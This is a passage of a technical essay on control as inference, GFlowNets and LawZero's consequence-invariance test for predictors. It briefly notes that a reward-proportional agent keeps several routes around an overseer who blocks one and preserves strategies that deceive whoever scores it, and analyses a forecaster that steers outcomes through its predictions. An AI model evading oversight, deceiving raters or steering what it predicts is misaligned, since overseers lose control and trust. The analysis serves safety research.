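Levine traces the risk-seeking to the posterior's dynamics. Conditioning on optimality changes the probability of each next state as well as the probability of each action, as if the agent had some control over chance and paid a penalty for using it. His remedy is to consider only the trajectory distributions that an agent could actually produce, which keep the true dynamics and vary only the policy:

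q(τ) = p(s₁) × Π π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a)

The aim is then to find the q closest to the posterior in reverse KL. Both distributions contain the same starting probability and the same dynamics, so these terms cancel, which leaves

D(q‖posterior) = ln Z − E[Σ r(s, a)] + E[Σ ln (π(a | s) / π0(a | s))]

where Z is the posterior's normalizing constant and E is an average over q. Minimizing this divergence means maximizing expected reward minus a KL penalty at each step. With a uniform action prior, the penalty equals a constant minus the policy's *entropy*, which measures how random its choices are. The agent therefore maximizes expected reward plus entropy, an objective that researchers call *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*.

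The policy still has the form π0(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)) divided by a constant, but the recursion for Q now takes a plain average over next states:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

For the gamble, Q is the average payment, 0.4. Its factor is exp(0.4), or 1.49, compared with 2.72 for the safe act, so the agent gambles with probability 0.35 and earns 0.79 on average. It still gambles this often because the entropy term rewards randomness, and lowering the temperature reduces that effect.

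| Temperature | Probability of gambling, literal posterior | Probability of gambling, dynamics fixed |
|---|---|---|
| β → ∞ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| β = 5 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| β = 1 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| β → 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the temperature β is high, the two versions nearly agree. As β falls, the version with fixed dynamics approaches ordinary reward maximization, while the literal posterior moves towards the action with the best possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. The essay chatbot approached reward maximization as β fell because each reply had a fixed reward.

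In longer problems, the optimism also affects earlier decisions. Suppose one step before this choice, the agent can either go home for a reward of 1.2 or enter a room where it must pick the safe act or the gamble. Going home gives a higher reward than the average for either option in the room. The literal recursion gives the room a value of ln 4.54, or 1.51, so the agent enters 58% of the time. With the dynamics fixed, the room's value is 0.74 and the agent enters 39% of the time.

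No policy can reproduce the literal posterior, because no policy can make the gamble win 86% of the time. In the one-choice problem, the two versions are the closest achievable policies under the two directions of the KL divergence.

| Policy | Reverse KL to the posterior (nats) | Forward KL from the posterior (nats) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles with probability 0.70 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 0.58 |
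| Gambles with probability 0.35 | 0.77 | 1.36 | 0.79 |

Forward and reverse KL lead to policies that prefer opposite actions. Forward KL averages over the posterior's trajectories, most of which are lucky, so the policy that best imitates their actions gambles often. Reverse KL averages over the trajectories the agent would experience, in which most gambles lose, so its policy prefers not to gamble.

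Variational inference alone does not remove the optimism. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) explains that control as inference leaves only the policy free, and that a different factorization of the approximation tilts the dynamics towards high-value next states. The correction therefore depends on the designer specifying which parts of the trajectory the agent controls, because Bayes' rule treats actions and chance outcomes alike as unknowns to revise given the evidence.

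### Success as news and success as an effect

An agent built on either version favors some actions because of what they may bring about. If the gamble's chance of winning drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the literal posterior's probability of gambling falls from 0.70 to 0.36, and the fixed-dynamics probability falls from 0.35 to 0.28. Raising the prize would increase both probabilities.

Computing the literal posterior means taking success as observed and inferring both what the agent probably did and how lucky it probably was. When the dynamics are held fixed, success is instead the goal, and the calculation finds which way of acting would lead to high reward under the true transition probabilities.

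Someone estimating the chance of rain is right to treat the barometer's fall as evidence, because it really happened. In the gamble, the designer has only assumed the "yes", as with the optimality variable in the previous section, and the revised odds of winning follow from that assumption.

Holding the dynamics fixed corrects the odds, but it also makes the policy pursue reward more directly. At each state the target is still a prior times a factor, as it was for the essay chatbot, but the factor exp(Q) now includes an average over the action's likely consequences. The posterior form therefore doesn't show that a system is indifferent to its effects, since an agent of this kind takes them into account when it plans.

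Active inference, a theory of brain function from computational neuroscience, replaces the explicit reward with preferred future observations. As *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes, the designer writes these preferences into the model and infers the actions that fit them. The preferences play the same role as the optimality variables and can cause the same problem. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) notes that conditioning on reaching a goal favours trajectories in which unlikely events bring the goal about. It also describes an entropy correction that makes the procedure maximize expected reward again.

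### Learning from lucky runs

A popular way of training agents also uses the literal posterior, though this is easy to miss. Developers collect past runs and train a model to predict which action the agent took, given the state and the total reward that followed. They then give the model a high total reward as input and carry out the action it predicts. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer.

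Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested this method on a gambling task with three actions. One action always pays 1. Another loses 2.5 on average but sometimes pays 1. The data came from an agent that chose all three equally often, and a third of the runs that paid 1 had used the losing action. A model that imitates those runs averages −0.17, even with unlimited data, because selecting only runs that paid 1 leaves out the runs in which the same action lost. Paster and colleagues add that most benchmarks don't reveal this flaw because they involve little or no chance.

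They also prove that a model trained this way can reliably achieve a goal if and only if conditioning on the goal leaves the dynamics unchanged. In the safe-or-gamble problem, conditioning on a reward of 4 raises the probability of winning from 0.1 to 1, so the model can't reliably achieve that goal.

Their method sorts past runs into clusters that don't depend on luck, then labels each run with its cluster's average reward. In the safe-or-gamble problem, every safe run would be labelled 1 and every gamble 0.4, so asking for 1 would produce the safe act. On their gambling task, the method scored the maximum of 1.0, against −0.02 for a Decision Transformer. It also did better in the puzzle game 2048 and in Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) argues that conditioning on average reward can still blend two very different behaviours that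 have the same average.

A result in Russo's *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) seems to contradict these failures. For runs that either succeed or fail, Russo proves that a policy that exactly imitates the actions in successful runs succeeds at least as often as the original policy. Imitation can't recreate the luck in those runs, so Russo warns against confusing the states they visited with the states the new policy will visit. The guarantee still holds because actions that succeed more often appear more often among the successes.

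The two results are compatible because one concerns the success rate and the other concerns average reward. In the safe-or-gamble problem, where success means acceptance by the lottery, moving from random choice to the literal posterior's policy raises the acceptance rate from 8.3% to 9.7%, as Russo's theorem requires, while average reward falls from 0.70 to 0.58. In the task of Paster and colleagues, imitation likewise raises the chance of earning exactly 1 from 50% to 83%, but the losing action loses so much when it fails that average reward is still negative.

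The agent's behavior therefore depends heavily on which event it is conditioned on. Some methods count a run as successful when its reward passes a threshold. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) shows that the cross-entropy method, a common planning algorithm, amounts to this choice of optimality variable. If the threshold is a reward of at least 1, the conditioned agent gambles 9% of the time and averages a reward of 0.95. If the threshold is 4, it always gambles and averages 0.4. Russo warns that thresholds can speed up improvement on the chosen event while moving the policy away from the real objective.

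None of this affects a language model writing a single reply, because adding a given word to a text always produces the same longer text. Russo gives text generation as an example in which success doesn't depend on an action happening to turn out well. The link between RLHF and conditioning therefore holds as long as the trajectory contains only the model's own words and the reward depends only on them. In a conversation, though, the student's next message is partly a matter of chance. If developers fine-tuned a chatbot on conversations that ended well, the examples would include some in which the chatbot opened bluntly and the student happened to be forgiving.

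### When the agent doesn't know the odds

So far we have assumed that the agent knows its environment. In most reinforcement learning it doesn't, and has to learn about it by acting. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue that control as inference leaves out the agent's uncertainty about its environment.

In their example, the agent knows the reward of every action except one. Suppose there are ten actions. The first gives a reward of 1, and eight others give 0.999. The tenth gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers both equally likely. Trying the tenth action once reveals which. At worst, the agent gets 3 less than the first action would have given, and at best it gains an extra 1 in every later round, so the trial is worthwhile if many rounds remain.

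Standard implementations of control as inference replace the unknown reward with its average of 0. The agent then picks the tenth action only 4% of the time at β = 1 and 0.2% at β = 0.25, even though that action has a 0.5 probability of being the best. O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that the framework's "posterior" is generally not closely related to the probability that an action is optimal given the data so far. The name "optimality variable" is therefore misleading, since the variable represents exponentiated reward and not what the agent has yet to learn.

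K-learning, the fix they suggest, averages the exponential over the agent's uncertainty about the action's value. At β = 1, the factor for the tenth action becomes the average of exp(2) and exp(−2), which is 3.76, instead of exp(0), which is 1. The agent then tries that action 13% of the time, compared with 75% at β = 0.25.

This is the same average of exponentials that made an agent following the literal posterior gamble too much. Optimism about a dice roll hurts the agent because the next roll is no more likely to win than the last. But when the agent is uncertain about a fixed fact, the same optimism leads it to run a test, and the result removes the uncertainty. An agent therefore needs to treat chance and ignorance differently, which it can't do with a model that combines them in one average.

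O'Donoghue and colleagues compare methods by *regret*, the total reward lost relative to an agent that knew the best action from the start. On the unknown-action problem, the ideal strategy has an average regret of 1.5 and K-learning has at most 2.2. The regret of soft Q-learning, a standard control-as-inference algorithm, grows with the number of actions. Neural-network versions showed a similar gap on a grid where the agent earns a reward only by moving right at every step. O'Donoghue and colleagues concede that control-as-inference algorithms are easy to implement and can work extremely well where exploration is not the main difficulty.

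*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) defines optimality without exponentiated rewards. Its central quantity is the probability, given the data so far, that the optimal policy would visit a particular state and take a particular action there.

They illustrate it with a chain of states. The last state gives a reward of either 1 or −1, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. Each move to the right carries a tiny penalty, and the agent can leave at any point without one. At each state, moving right has a 50% chance of being the best action. An agent that moves right with that probability, choosing independently at each state, nearly always leaves early, and the expected number of attempts to reach the end roughly doubles with each extra state.

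The repaired calculation also conditions on the agent having acted optimally up to now. Moving right even once is optimal only if the last state gives a reward of 1, so an agent that has started should continue to the end. It gets there within two attempts on average. Thompson sampling behaves similarly. It draws one possible environment from the agent's current beliefs, then follows the best policy for that environment for a whole attempt. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling's average behaviour matches their quantity exactly.

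Computing the quantity directly is impractical for most problems, so the paper derives an approximation called VAPOR and proves a bound on its regret. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version matched a standard agent's peak score with about half as much play. It needed about two-thirds as much play as the same agent with a fixed entropy bonus.

This repair brings control closer to ordinary inference, because the agent conditions only on rewards and transitions it has already observed, rather than on an assumed future success. But its hypotheses are about which actions earn the most reward, and it then takes those actions, so it still chooses actions for their consequences.

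## GFlowNets and sampling in proportion to reward

Control as inference produces a distribution over trajectories, which suits a robot whose every movement matters. A chemist looking for a new drug cares about the finished molecule, not the order in which a program added its parts. A *GFlowNet*, short for generative flow network, is a sampler for problems like the chemist's. It builds an object x step by step, and training aims to make the probability of each finished object proportional to its reward R(x), which is never negative:

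P(x) = R(x) / Z, where Z = Σ R(x)

The sum runs over all finished objects. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in 2021, and *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) sets out its general theory. The second paper's lead author, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero.

This target is a posterior whenever R(x) is a prior times a likelihood. If the essay chatbot were a GFlowNet whose reward for each reply was the reply's prior times its likelihood, it would flatter 42% of the time, as before. If R(x) were the satisfaction rate alone, it would flatter 56% of the time, which is the posterior for a chatbot that starts with three equally likely replies.

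Three replies are easy to list, but a standard molecule-building benchmark has about 10¹⁶ states, too many to compute Z by adding up rewards. An older family of methods, Markov chain Monte Carlo, avoids computing Z by making a long series of random changes to an object, but it can take a very long time to move from one group of high-reward objects to another. A GFlowNet searches during training and then builds each new object in a single pass. *GFlowNet Foundations* acknowledges that this helps only if the high-reward objects share some pattern that the network can learn.

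### Flows through a construction graph

The possible constructions form a graph in which each state is a partly built object and each edge is a step that adds something. Every route starts from the empty object and ends at a finished one. The graph can't contain loops. If a step can be undone, adding a step counter to the state removes the loop.

Imagine pouring water into the empty object at a rate of Z and letting it divide at every state. The flow F(s) is the amount passing through state s, and F(s → s′) is the amount passing along one edge. *Flow conservation* requires the flow into each intermediate state to equal the flow out of it, and the flow that arrives at a finished object x must equal R(x). Two policies follow from the flows:

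P_F(s′ | s) = F(s → s′) / F(s)

P_B(s | s′) = F(s → s′) / F(s′)

The *forward policy* P_F builds objects. The *backward policy* P_B takes them apart, by giving the probability that an object in state s′ was in state s one step earlier. Multiplying along a complete trajectory gives the *trajectory-balance* equation:

Z × Π P_F(s′ | s) = R(x) × Π P_B(s | s′)

This equation guarantees that objects are sampled in proportion to their reward. When both sides are summed over every route to the same object x, the left side becomes Z times P(x), the probability of producing x. The right side becomes R(x), because the backward probabilities of all the routes to x add up to 1. So P(x) = R(x) / Z.

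Training turns the equation into a loss, the squared difference between the logarithms of its two sides:

L(τ) = { ln [Z Π P_F(s′ | s)] − ln [R(x) Π P_B(s | s′)] }²

The network learns the forward policy and an estimate of Z, and the designer can either fix the backward policy or have the network learn it too. A related loss, *detailed balance*, compares F(s) P_F(s′ | s) with F(s′) P_B(s | s′) on each edge. Each loss reaches zero everywhere only when the flows are correct. The training trajectories don't have to come from the current policy, as long as every trajectory has some chance of appearing.

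### Two routes to one molecule

Suppose a program can build only two molecules from the fragments A, B and C. Molecule x₁ contains one A and one B, which the program can add in either order. Molecule x₂ contains two copies of C, so the program can build it in only one way. Both have a reward of 1, so they should be equally common.

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning does not make x₁ and x₂ equally common. If the program receives ln R(x) at the end, every trajectory has a total reward of zero, so the best policy at a temperature of 1 is the most random one. That policy starts with each fragment a third of the time and produces x₁ twice as often as x₂, because x₁ can be reached by two routes. A backward policy that splits the weight of x₁ equally between those routes corrects this.

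| Construction | Without correction | Backward probability | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B (x₁) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| B, then A (x₁) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C, then C (x₂) | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |

The corrected column satisfies trajectory balance with Z = 2. For the first route, 2 × 1/4 equals 1 × 1/2, and for the last, 2 × 1/2 equals 1 × 1.

The backward policy doesn't have to split the weight of x₁ equally between its two routes. If it gives 90% to the route starting with A, the first-step probabilities become 0.45, 0.05 and 0.5, and the two molecules are still equally common. *GFlowNet Foundations* points out that designers can use this freedom to favour shorter routes or make learning easier.

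Without the correction, an object with n(x) routes appears with probability proportional to n(x)R(x). The bias grows quickly, because a program can add ten different fragments in more than 3.6 million orders but ten identical ones in only one. In *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) describe the difference as one between a distribution over how objects are made and a distribution over outcomes. In Bayesian terms, the uncorrected method has an unintended prior under which every construction is equally likely, so x₁ starts with a probability of two thirds regardless of its chemistry.

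### From trees to general graphs

The original 2021 paper proved that GFlowNets and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning agree when the graph is a tree, where each object has only one route. A language model that writes from left to right works on a tree, because it can build each text in only one order. For such a model, choosing R(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) makes the GFlowNet's target identical to the optimum of KL-regularized training. The 2021 paper found the path-count bias on other graphs, and *GFlowNet Foundations* concluded that the connection held only on trees.

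*Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) proved this conclusion wrong. It fixes a backward policy and gives the agent a reward of ln P_B(s | s′) for each construction step, plus ln R(x) for the finished object. The optimal policy of this entropy-regularized problem is the GFlowNet's forward policy. The proof works backwards from the finished objects and shows that the optimal value of each state is the logarithm of the flow through it. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) lists the corresponding terms in the two frameworks, and the two-molecule example gives numbers for each.

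| GFlowNet | Entropy-regularized RL | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Forward policy | Optimal policy | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 for the first step |
| Log of backward probability | Reward for a construction step | −0.69 for the step that completes x₁, 0 for all others |
| Log of R(x) | Reward for the finished object | 0 for both molecules |
| Log of the flow through a state | Optimal value of that state | −0.69 after A or B, 0 after C |
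| ln Z | Optimal value at the start | 0.69 |

Tiapkin and colleagues also show that any policy's score (expected reward plus entropy) is ln Z minus the reverse KL divergence between the policy's trajectories and the target's. This is the same identity as for KL-regularized training, with trajectories in place of outputs. In the example, a policy that starts with each fragment a third of the time scores 0.64, which is 0.06 below the maximum. A policy that starts with A half the time and C half the time scores only 0.35, even though it produces the two molecules equally often, because it never uses one of the routes to which the backward policy assigns probability. The divergence over trajectories is always at least as large as the divergence over finished objects, so a score near the maximum guarantees accurate sampling, but a policy can also sample accurately with a low score.

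The theorem assumes no discounting of later rewards and a temperature of exactly 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the rewards would count double. This would square the weights of the three routes to 1/4, 1/4 and 1, making x₁ half as common as x₂. Multiplying the step rewards by the temperature fixes this. Deleu and colleagues prove the general version, in which the correction can be spread over the trajectory in any way that gives the right total.

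These details explain why the 2021 paper reported poor results with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Its version gave no reward for intermediate steps, so its target was the wrong distribution. Tiapkin and colleagues add that its entropy weight was below 1, while Zykova-Myzina and colleagues say the entropy term was missing, in which case the optimum is just the object with the highest reward. With both problems corrected, their version of PPO learned faster than standard GFlowNet losses on a range of benchmarks, including molecule generation. The old result therefore doesn't show that reinforcement-learning algorithms are bad at sampling.

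The theorem doesn't cover a backward policy that changes during training. Gritsaev, Morozov and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization*, explain that learning both policies together amounts to reinforcement learning with rewards that keep changing. They propose alternating between updating the backward policy to better predict the routes the forward policy took and improving the forward policy for the resulting rewards. The gap in the theorem matters in practice because learning the backward policy often speeds up training. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) gives this gap as the main reason why maximum-entropy reinforcement learning doesn't make GFlowNets redundant. But the gap concerns only how training reaches the target, since any backward policy that satisfies trajectory balance gives the same distribution over finished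 objects.

### Uncertain construction steps

The theorem also assumes that each step has a known, certain result. This is usually true of a GFlowNet, because its designer defines the construction graph. *Improving GFlowNets with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Morozov, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024) relies on this to let the sampler look ahead, since it can simulate any trajectory without interacting with an external environment.

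Now suppose a laboratory robot carries out the steps with real chemicals. It adds a fragment that attaches on the left 90% of the time and on the right 10% of the time, and the two resulting molecules have equal rewards. If this reaction is the only way to make them, every policy produces nine of the first for each of the second, so no forward policy can match the target, just as no policy could make the gamble in the previous section win 86% of the time. *GFlowNet Foundations* acknowledges that the original formulation requires deterministic environments and suggests ways to extend it.

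The reward can also be random, in which case the squared loss pulls the policy towards the average of ln R(x), as *GFlowNet Foundations* notes. In the safe-or-gamble problem, let R be the exponential of the payment, and treat the two acts as the objects. The average of ln R is 1 for the safe act and 0.4 for the gamble, so the GFlowNet gambles with probability 0.35, like the agent that holds the dynamics fixed. If the designer averaged R first and then took the logarithm, the GFlowNet would gamble with probability 0.70, like the over-optimistic literal posterior. The order of these two steps therefore determines which of the two versions of control as inference the GFlowNet matches.

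### Two meanings of R

The reward can measure how well a hypothesis fits data. A researcher might have survey data on exercise and mood, and three hypotheses: exercise improves mood, good mood leads to exercise, or the two are unrelated. Suppose the hypotheses are equally likely beforehand and the data are eight times as likely under each of the first two as under the third. A GFlowNet with R(x) equal to prior times likelihood samples each of the first two 47% of the time and the third 6% of the time. A reward maximizer could return only one of the first two, although the survey data support both equally.

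A GFlowNet is unnecessary for three hypotheses, but the number of possible causal diagrams grows very quickly with the number of variables. *GFlowNet Foundations* describes a system that builds such diagrams one arrow at a time and approximately samples from the posterior given a dataset. Its actions are internal to the computation, so adding an arrow changes a diagram in the computer's memory but not the world or the dataset. Even if the researcher reads the output and takes up running, the reward of each hypothesis stays the same.

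The reward can instead measure how well a task went, as in *SkillFlow* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which trains a language model to supervise a second, frozen model on tasks such as answering questions, writing code and making decisions in an interactive environment. At each step, the supervisor can call on a skill from a library, give the second model something to do, or accept the result. The target gives each sequence of actions a probability proportional to a power of the reward.

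SkillFlow uses a form of the trajectory-balance loss, divided by the square of the trajectory's length. Its state is the entire history of the interaction, so the graph is a tree and the path-count problem doesn't arise. However, the second model's feedback is partly random. Zhang and colleagues therefore condition the target on the reasoning and feedback that actually occurred. But the supervisor has to choose each action before it sees the feedback, so it can't follow a different target for each possible response.

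SkillFlow's claim of reward-proportional sampling also requires its backward policy to contribute the same factor to every trajectory. On a tree, an ordinary backward policy meets this condition because each state has only one parent, so the factor is always 1. SkillFlow instead uses a learned probability of each action given the feedback that followed, to identify the steps that mattered. When the balance equation holds, the policy is therefore proportional to the powered reward times this learned factor.

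The hypothesis sampler and the supervisor minimize nearly the same squared difference, but they respond differently to consequences. If one of the supervisor's actions starts to produce better results, the reward for that action rises and training makes the action more common. The hypothesis sampler has no such mechanism because its likelihoods come from existing data. This difference depends entirely on what the designer puts into R.

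Molecule generation falls between the two. The construction steps are internal, as they are for hypotheses, but R(x) is a model's prediction of how strongly the molecule will bind to a protein. The GFlowNet is therefore more likely to sample a molecule that is predicted to be useful, even though building it in memory has no effect on any protein. This shows that R does not necessarily measure truth when the actions are internal.

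### Whether proportional sampling is safer

A reward maximizer picks whatever its reward function ranks highest, even when that ranking is a mistake. A proportional sampler picks a variety of outputs, which *GFlowNet Foundations* cites as a defence against an inaccurate reward. One of its examples is scheduling the operations in a computer program. The GFlowNet uses a quick estimate of running time to propose a variety of schedules, and engineers then time them on the real hardware. The variety is useful because these timings are more reliable than the estimate.

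Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument for agents. A supervisor that has learned only one successful strategy has no alternative when a tool changes, so they want training to preserve several. They report better results than their baselines on 14 datasets. Those results suggest the method is useful, but they don't test whether a varied agent is safer. An agent with several ways to complete a task also has several ways to get around an overseer who blocks one of them. If some high-scoring strategies involve deceiving the person who gives the score, proportional sampling preserves those too.

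Designers can adjust the variety of samples by raising the reward to a power k, so that P(x) is proportional to R(x)ᵏ. The papers usually call this exponent β, and it acts as an inverse temperature. Tiapkin and colleagues use exponents of 4, 8, 10 and 16 in their molecule experiments. An object with twice the reward of another is twice as likely to be sampled at k = 1, 16 times as likely at k = 4 and about 65,000 times as likely at k = 16.

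Whether sampling in proportion to reward is safer depends on where the reward is wrong or weak. In one case, a reward function gives nine good outputs a reward of 0.9 each and mistakenly gives a harmful one a reward of 1. In another, the reward is accurate, with one good output at 1 and a thousand harmful ones at 0.1 each.

| Exponent | Harmful share when the top score is a mistake | Harmful share when many outputs score low |
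|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 11% | 99% |
| k = 4 | 14% | 9% |
| k = 10 | 24% | nearly 0 |
| k = 16 | 37% | nearly 0 |
| k → ∞ | 100% | 0 |

In the first case, sampling is much safer than maximizing, and checking several samples would almost certainly turn up a good one. In the second, sampling at k = 1 is far more dangerous than maximizing, because a thousand small rewards add up to more than one large one. This matters for agents because there are usually many more ways to fail at a task than to succeed. SkillFlow even adds a small constant to every reward so that failed trajectories keep some probability, which the logarithm in the loss requires.

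"In proportion to reward" also means little until someone fixes the scale of the reward. Sampling in proportion to R¹⁶ is still proportional sampling, with R¹⁶ as the reward. The difference between sampling and maximizing is therefore a matter of degree, and anyone making a safety claim about proportional sampling has to specify the reward scale as well as the method.

For hypotheses, only k = 1 gives the posterior. A higher exponent counts the same data more than once, as lowering β did for the essay chatbot. In the exercise survey, k = 4 would cut the probability of the third hypothesis from 6% to about 0.01%. For completed tasks, designers choose the exponent by how much variety they want. A low exponent weakens the supervisor's preference for actions that earn a better result, but that preference disappears only at k = 0, when the reward no longer affects the supervisor's choices.

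## What it means for a target to ignore consequences

The task supervisor in the previous section comes to favour actions because of their results, and the hypothesis sampler does not. Consequence-independence should capture that difference, but we have described it only informally so far. Three tests from the research literature could make it exact. In a *symmetry test*, we relabel equally probable futures and check whether the predictions stay the same. In a *mechanism test*, we change how a system's outputs affect the world and check whether the system would then produce different outputs. In a *graph test*, we draw causes and effects as arrows and look for a path from the output to the score. These tests can give different results for the same system, so a claim that a target ignores consequences is incomplete without specifying the test.

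### Relabelling the future

LawZero's consequence-invariance is a symmetry test. Suppose two teams, Red and Blue, play separate matches tomorrow. Given the evidence, each has a 30% chance of winning, the results are independent, and a published forecast would encourage either team equally.

| Future | Probability | After swapping the teams |
|---|---|---|
| Both win | 0.09 | Both win |
| Only Red wins | 0.21 | Only Blue wins |
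| Only Blue wins | 0.21 | Only Red wins |
| Both lose | 0.49 | Both lose |

The swap pairs each future with an equally probable one and changes nothing that has already happened. A predictor that assigns 0.9 to Red and 0.3 to Blue therefore treats the teams differently when the evidence doesn't support it.

Bengio and colleagues generalize the swap. A *world* is a complete assignment of values to all variables, past and future, and P0 is the prior over worlds. The past includes the dataset, everything that could have caused it, and the question of which causal laws hold. The predictor's published answers belong to the future. A *consequence shuffle*, written σ, is an invertible map from worlds to worlds that meets two conditions:

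- It preserves the prior, so P0(σE) = P0(E) for every event E, where σE is the set of worlds that σ makes out of the worlds in E.
- It leaves every past variable as it was.

A shuffle also relabels statements. If y is "Red wins", then σy is "Blue wins". Writing Q(y | x) for the probability that predictor Q gives to y in context x, we can define a shuffled predictor σQ, which answers each question as Q would answer the relabelled one:

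(σQ)(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

Bengio and colleagues then define invariance separately for a predictor, an objective and a training process. In each case the condition must hold for every shuffle.

A *predictor* is consequence-invariant if Q = σQ wherever it can answer both versions of a question. In the example, it must give Red and Blue the same chance. It can still be inaccurate, since a predictor meets the condition if it gives both teams 0.9, or even if it answers every question with the same number.

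An *objective* J is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ). Suppose J is the squared distance from the correct probabilities. The predictor that overrates Red and its mirror image, which overrates Blue, both have a loss of 0.6² = 0.36. Suppose the designer then wants Red to win and subtracts 0.1 from the loss of any predictor whose published answers help Red. The first predictor's loss falls to 0.26 and the second's stays at 0.36, so the objective is no longer invariant.

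A *training process* ν is consequence-invariant if it treats mirror-image predictors alike at each update:

ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

Here ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁) is the probability that training moves from one predictor to the next. Any correction to a predictor that overrates Red must be as likely as the mirror-image correction to one that overrates Blue.

Bengio and colleagues require the objective and the training process to be invariant. They don't require this of every predictor along the way, because a randomly initialized network almost certainly makes lopsided errors. If mirror-image predictors are equally likely at the start, invariant training keeps them equally likely at every step, but a single run can still end with a predictor that overrates Red. In line with this, Bengio and colleagues changed their wording from an earlier version of the paper, which said that the predictor "has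 no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions, to "is given no stake" in the July 2026 version.

### Why a posterior on past data passes

The predictor's target is the posterior Pₙ(y | x) = P0(y | x, D), where D is the fixed dataset. Proposition 5.3 of the paper states that this target is consequence-invariant. The following proof applies to any shuffle σ and any context x that has positive probability alongside D.

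1. Pₙ(σy | σx) = P0(σy and σx and D) / P0(σx and D), by the definition of a posterior.
2. This equals P0(σy and σx and σD) / P0(σx and σD), because the dataset belongs to the past and a shuffle leaves the past alone, so σD = D.
3. This equals P0(σ(y and x and D)) / P0(σ(x and D)), because σ is invertible, so relabelling several statements separately gives the same event as relabelling them together.
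4. This equals P0(y and x and D) / P0(x and D), because σ preserves the prior.
5. This equals Pₙ(y | x), by the definition of a posterior again.

(The printed proof drops σ from two symbols near the end and finishes with P0 where it means Pₙ. Neither slip affects the result.)

The proof assumes that the dataset belongs to the past (line 2) and that the relabelling preserves the prior (line 4). It would hold even if the prior were not sensible or the data were unrepresentative. If the prior were slanted towards Red, swapping the teams would no longer preserve it, so the swap would not count as a shuffle and the slanted posterior would still pass. The assumption about the dataset is more fragile. If D contained an event that had not yet happened, such as a student's satisfaction with a reply, a shuffle could alter it and line 2 would fail.

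### A walk that follows its forecasts

Bengio and colleagues illustrate invariance with a forecaster that can influence what it predicts. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the forecaster publishes a probability q that the marker will go right. The true probability then becomes q, except that it can't fall below 1/4 or rise above 3/4. (The inequality in the paper's formula is reversed, which would make the probability 1 − q.) Any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 is correct once published, so a forecaster could be perfectly accurate and still push the marker towards a chosen point.

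The useful shuffle here is a mirror image. It flips all the random bits that decide the steps and replaces each published q with 1 − q, which exchanges left and right. Flipping fair bits preserves the prior. Replacing the forecasts preserves it too, provided that the prior over published forecasts is uniform, as the paper assumes. At position z, an invariant forecaster must therefore satisfy

Q(right | z) = Q(left | −z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

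Its forecasts at opposite positions add up to one, so its forecast at 0 is 1/2. We can check some steering rules against this condition using the published probability of a step to the right.

| Rule | At −3 | At −1 | At 0 | At 1 | At 3 | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull towards 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | No |
| Pull towards 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
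| Pull towards the nearer of 2 and −2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Yes |
| No pull | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |

The first rule fails because its forecasts at −1 and 1 add up to 1.5. To bring the marker to 2 from both sides, a forecaster has to push it to the right at both −1 and 1, which the mirror symmetry forbids. The forecaster can pull the marker towards 2 from one side only if it pulls just as hard towards −2 from the other.

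The pull towards 0 passes because the relabelling leaves the statement "the marker stays near 0" unchanged, so there is no equally probable rival for the forecaster to neglect. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which permits strong steering. After 100 steps, the marker is at 0 with probability 0.67 under this rule, compared with 0.08 without the pull.

A second version of the example closes the gap by adding more symmetry. The positions form a ring, and a random draw after deployment decides where the marker starts. Shuffling that draw can turn any position into any other, so an invariant forecaster has to publish the same forecast for every position and can't pull the marker towards any one of them. The protection therefore depends on how many shuffles turn an outcome into a distinct counterpart that people can also phrase as a question. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical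 caveat and leave analyzing it to later work.

### What the symmetry leaves open

If the prior over published forecasts were not uniform but certain that the forecasts would follow the first rule, the pull towards 2, then that rule would be the posterior and would count as invariant under Proposition 5.3. Bengio and colleagues conclude that any definition of invariance that the posterior satisfies must depend on the prior. They intend the prior to be broad and to favour short descriptions of the world, and they exclude deliberately engineered priors from their argument.

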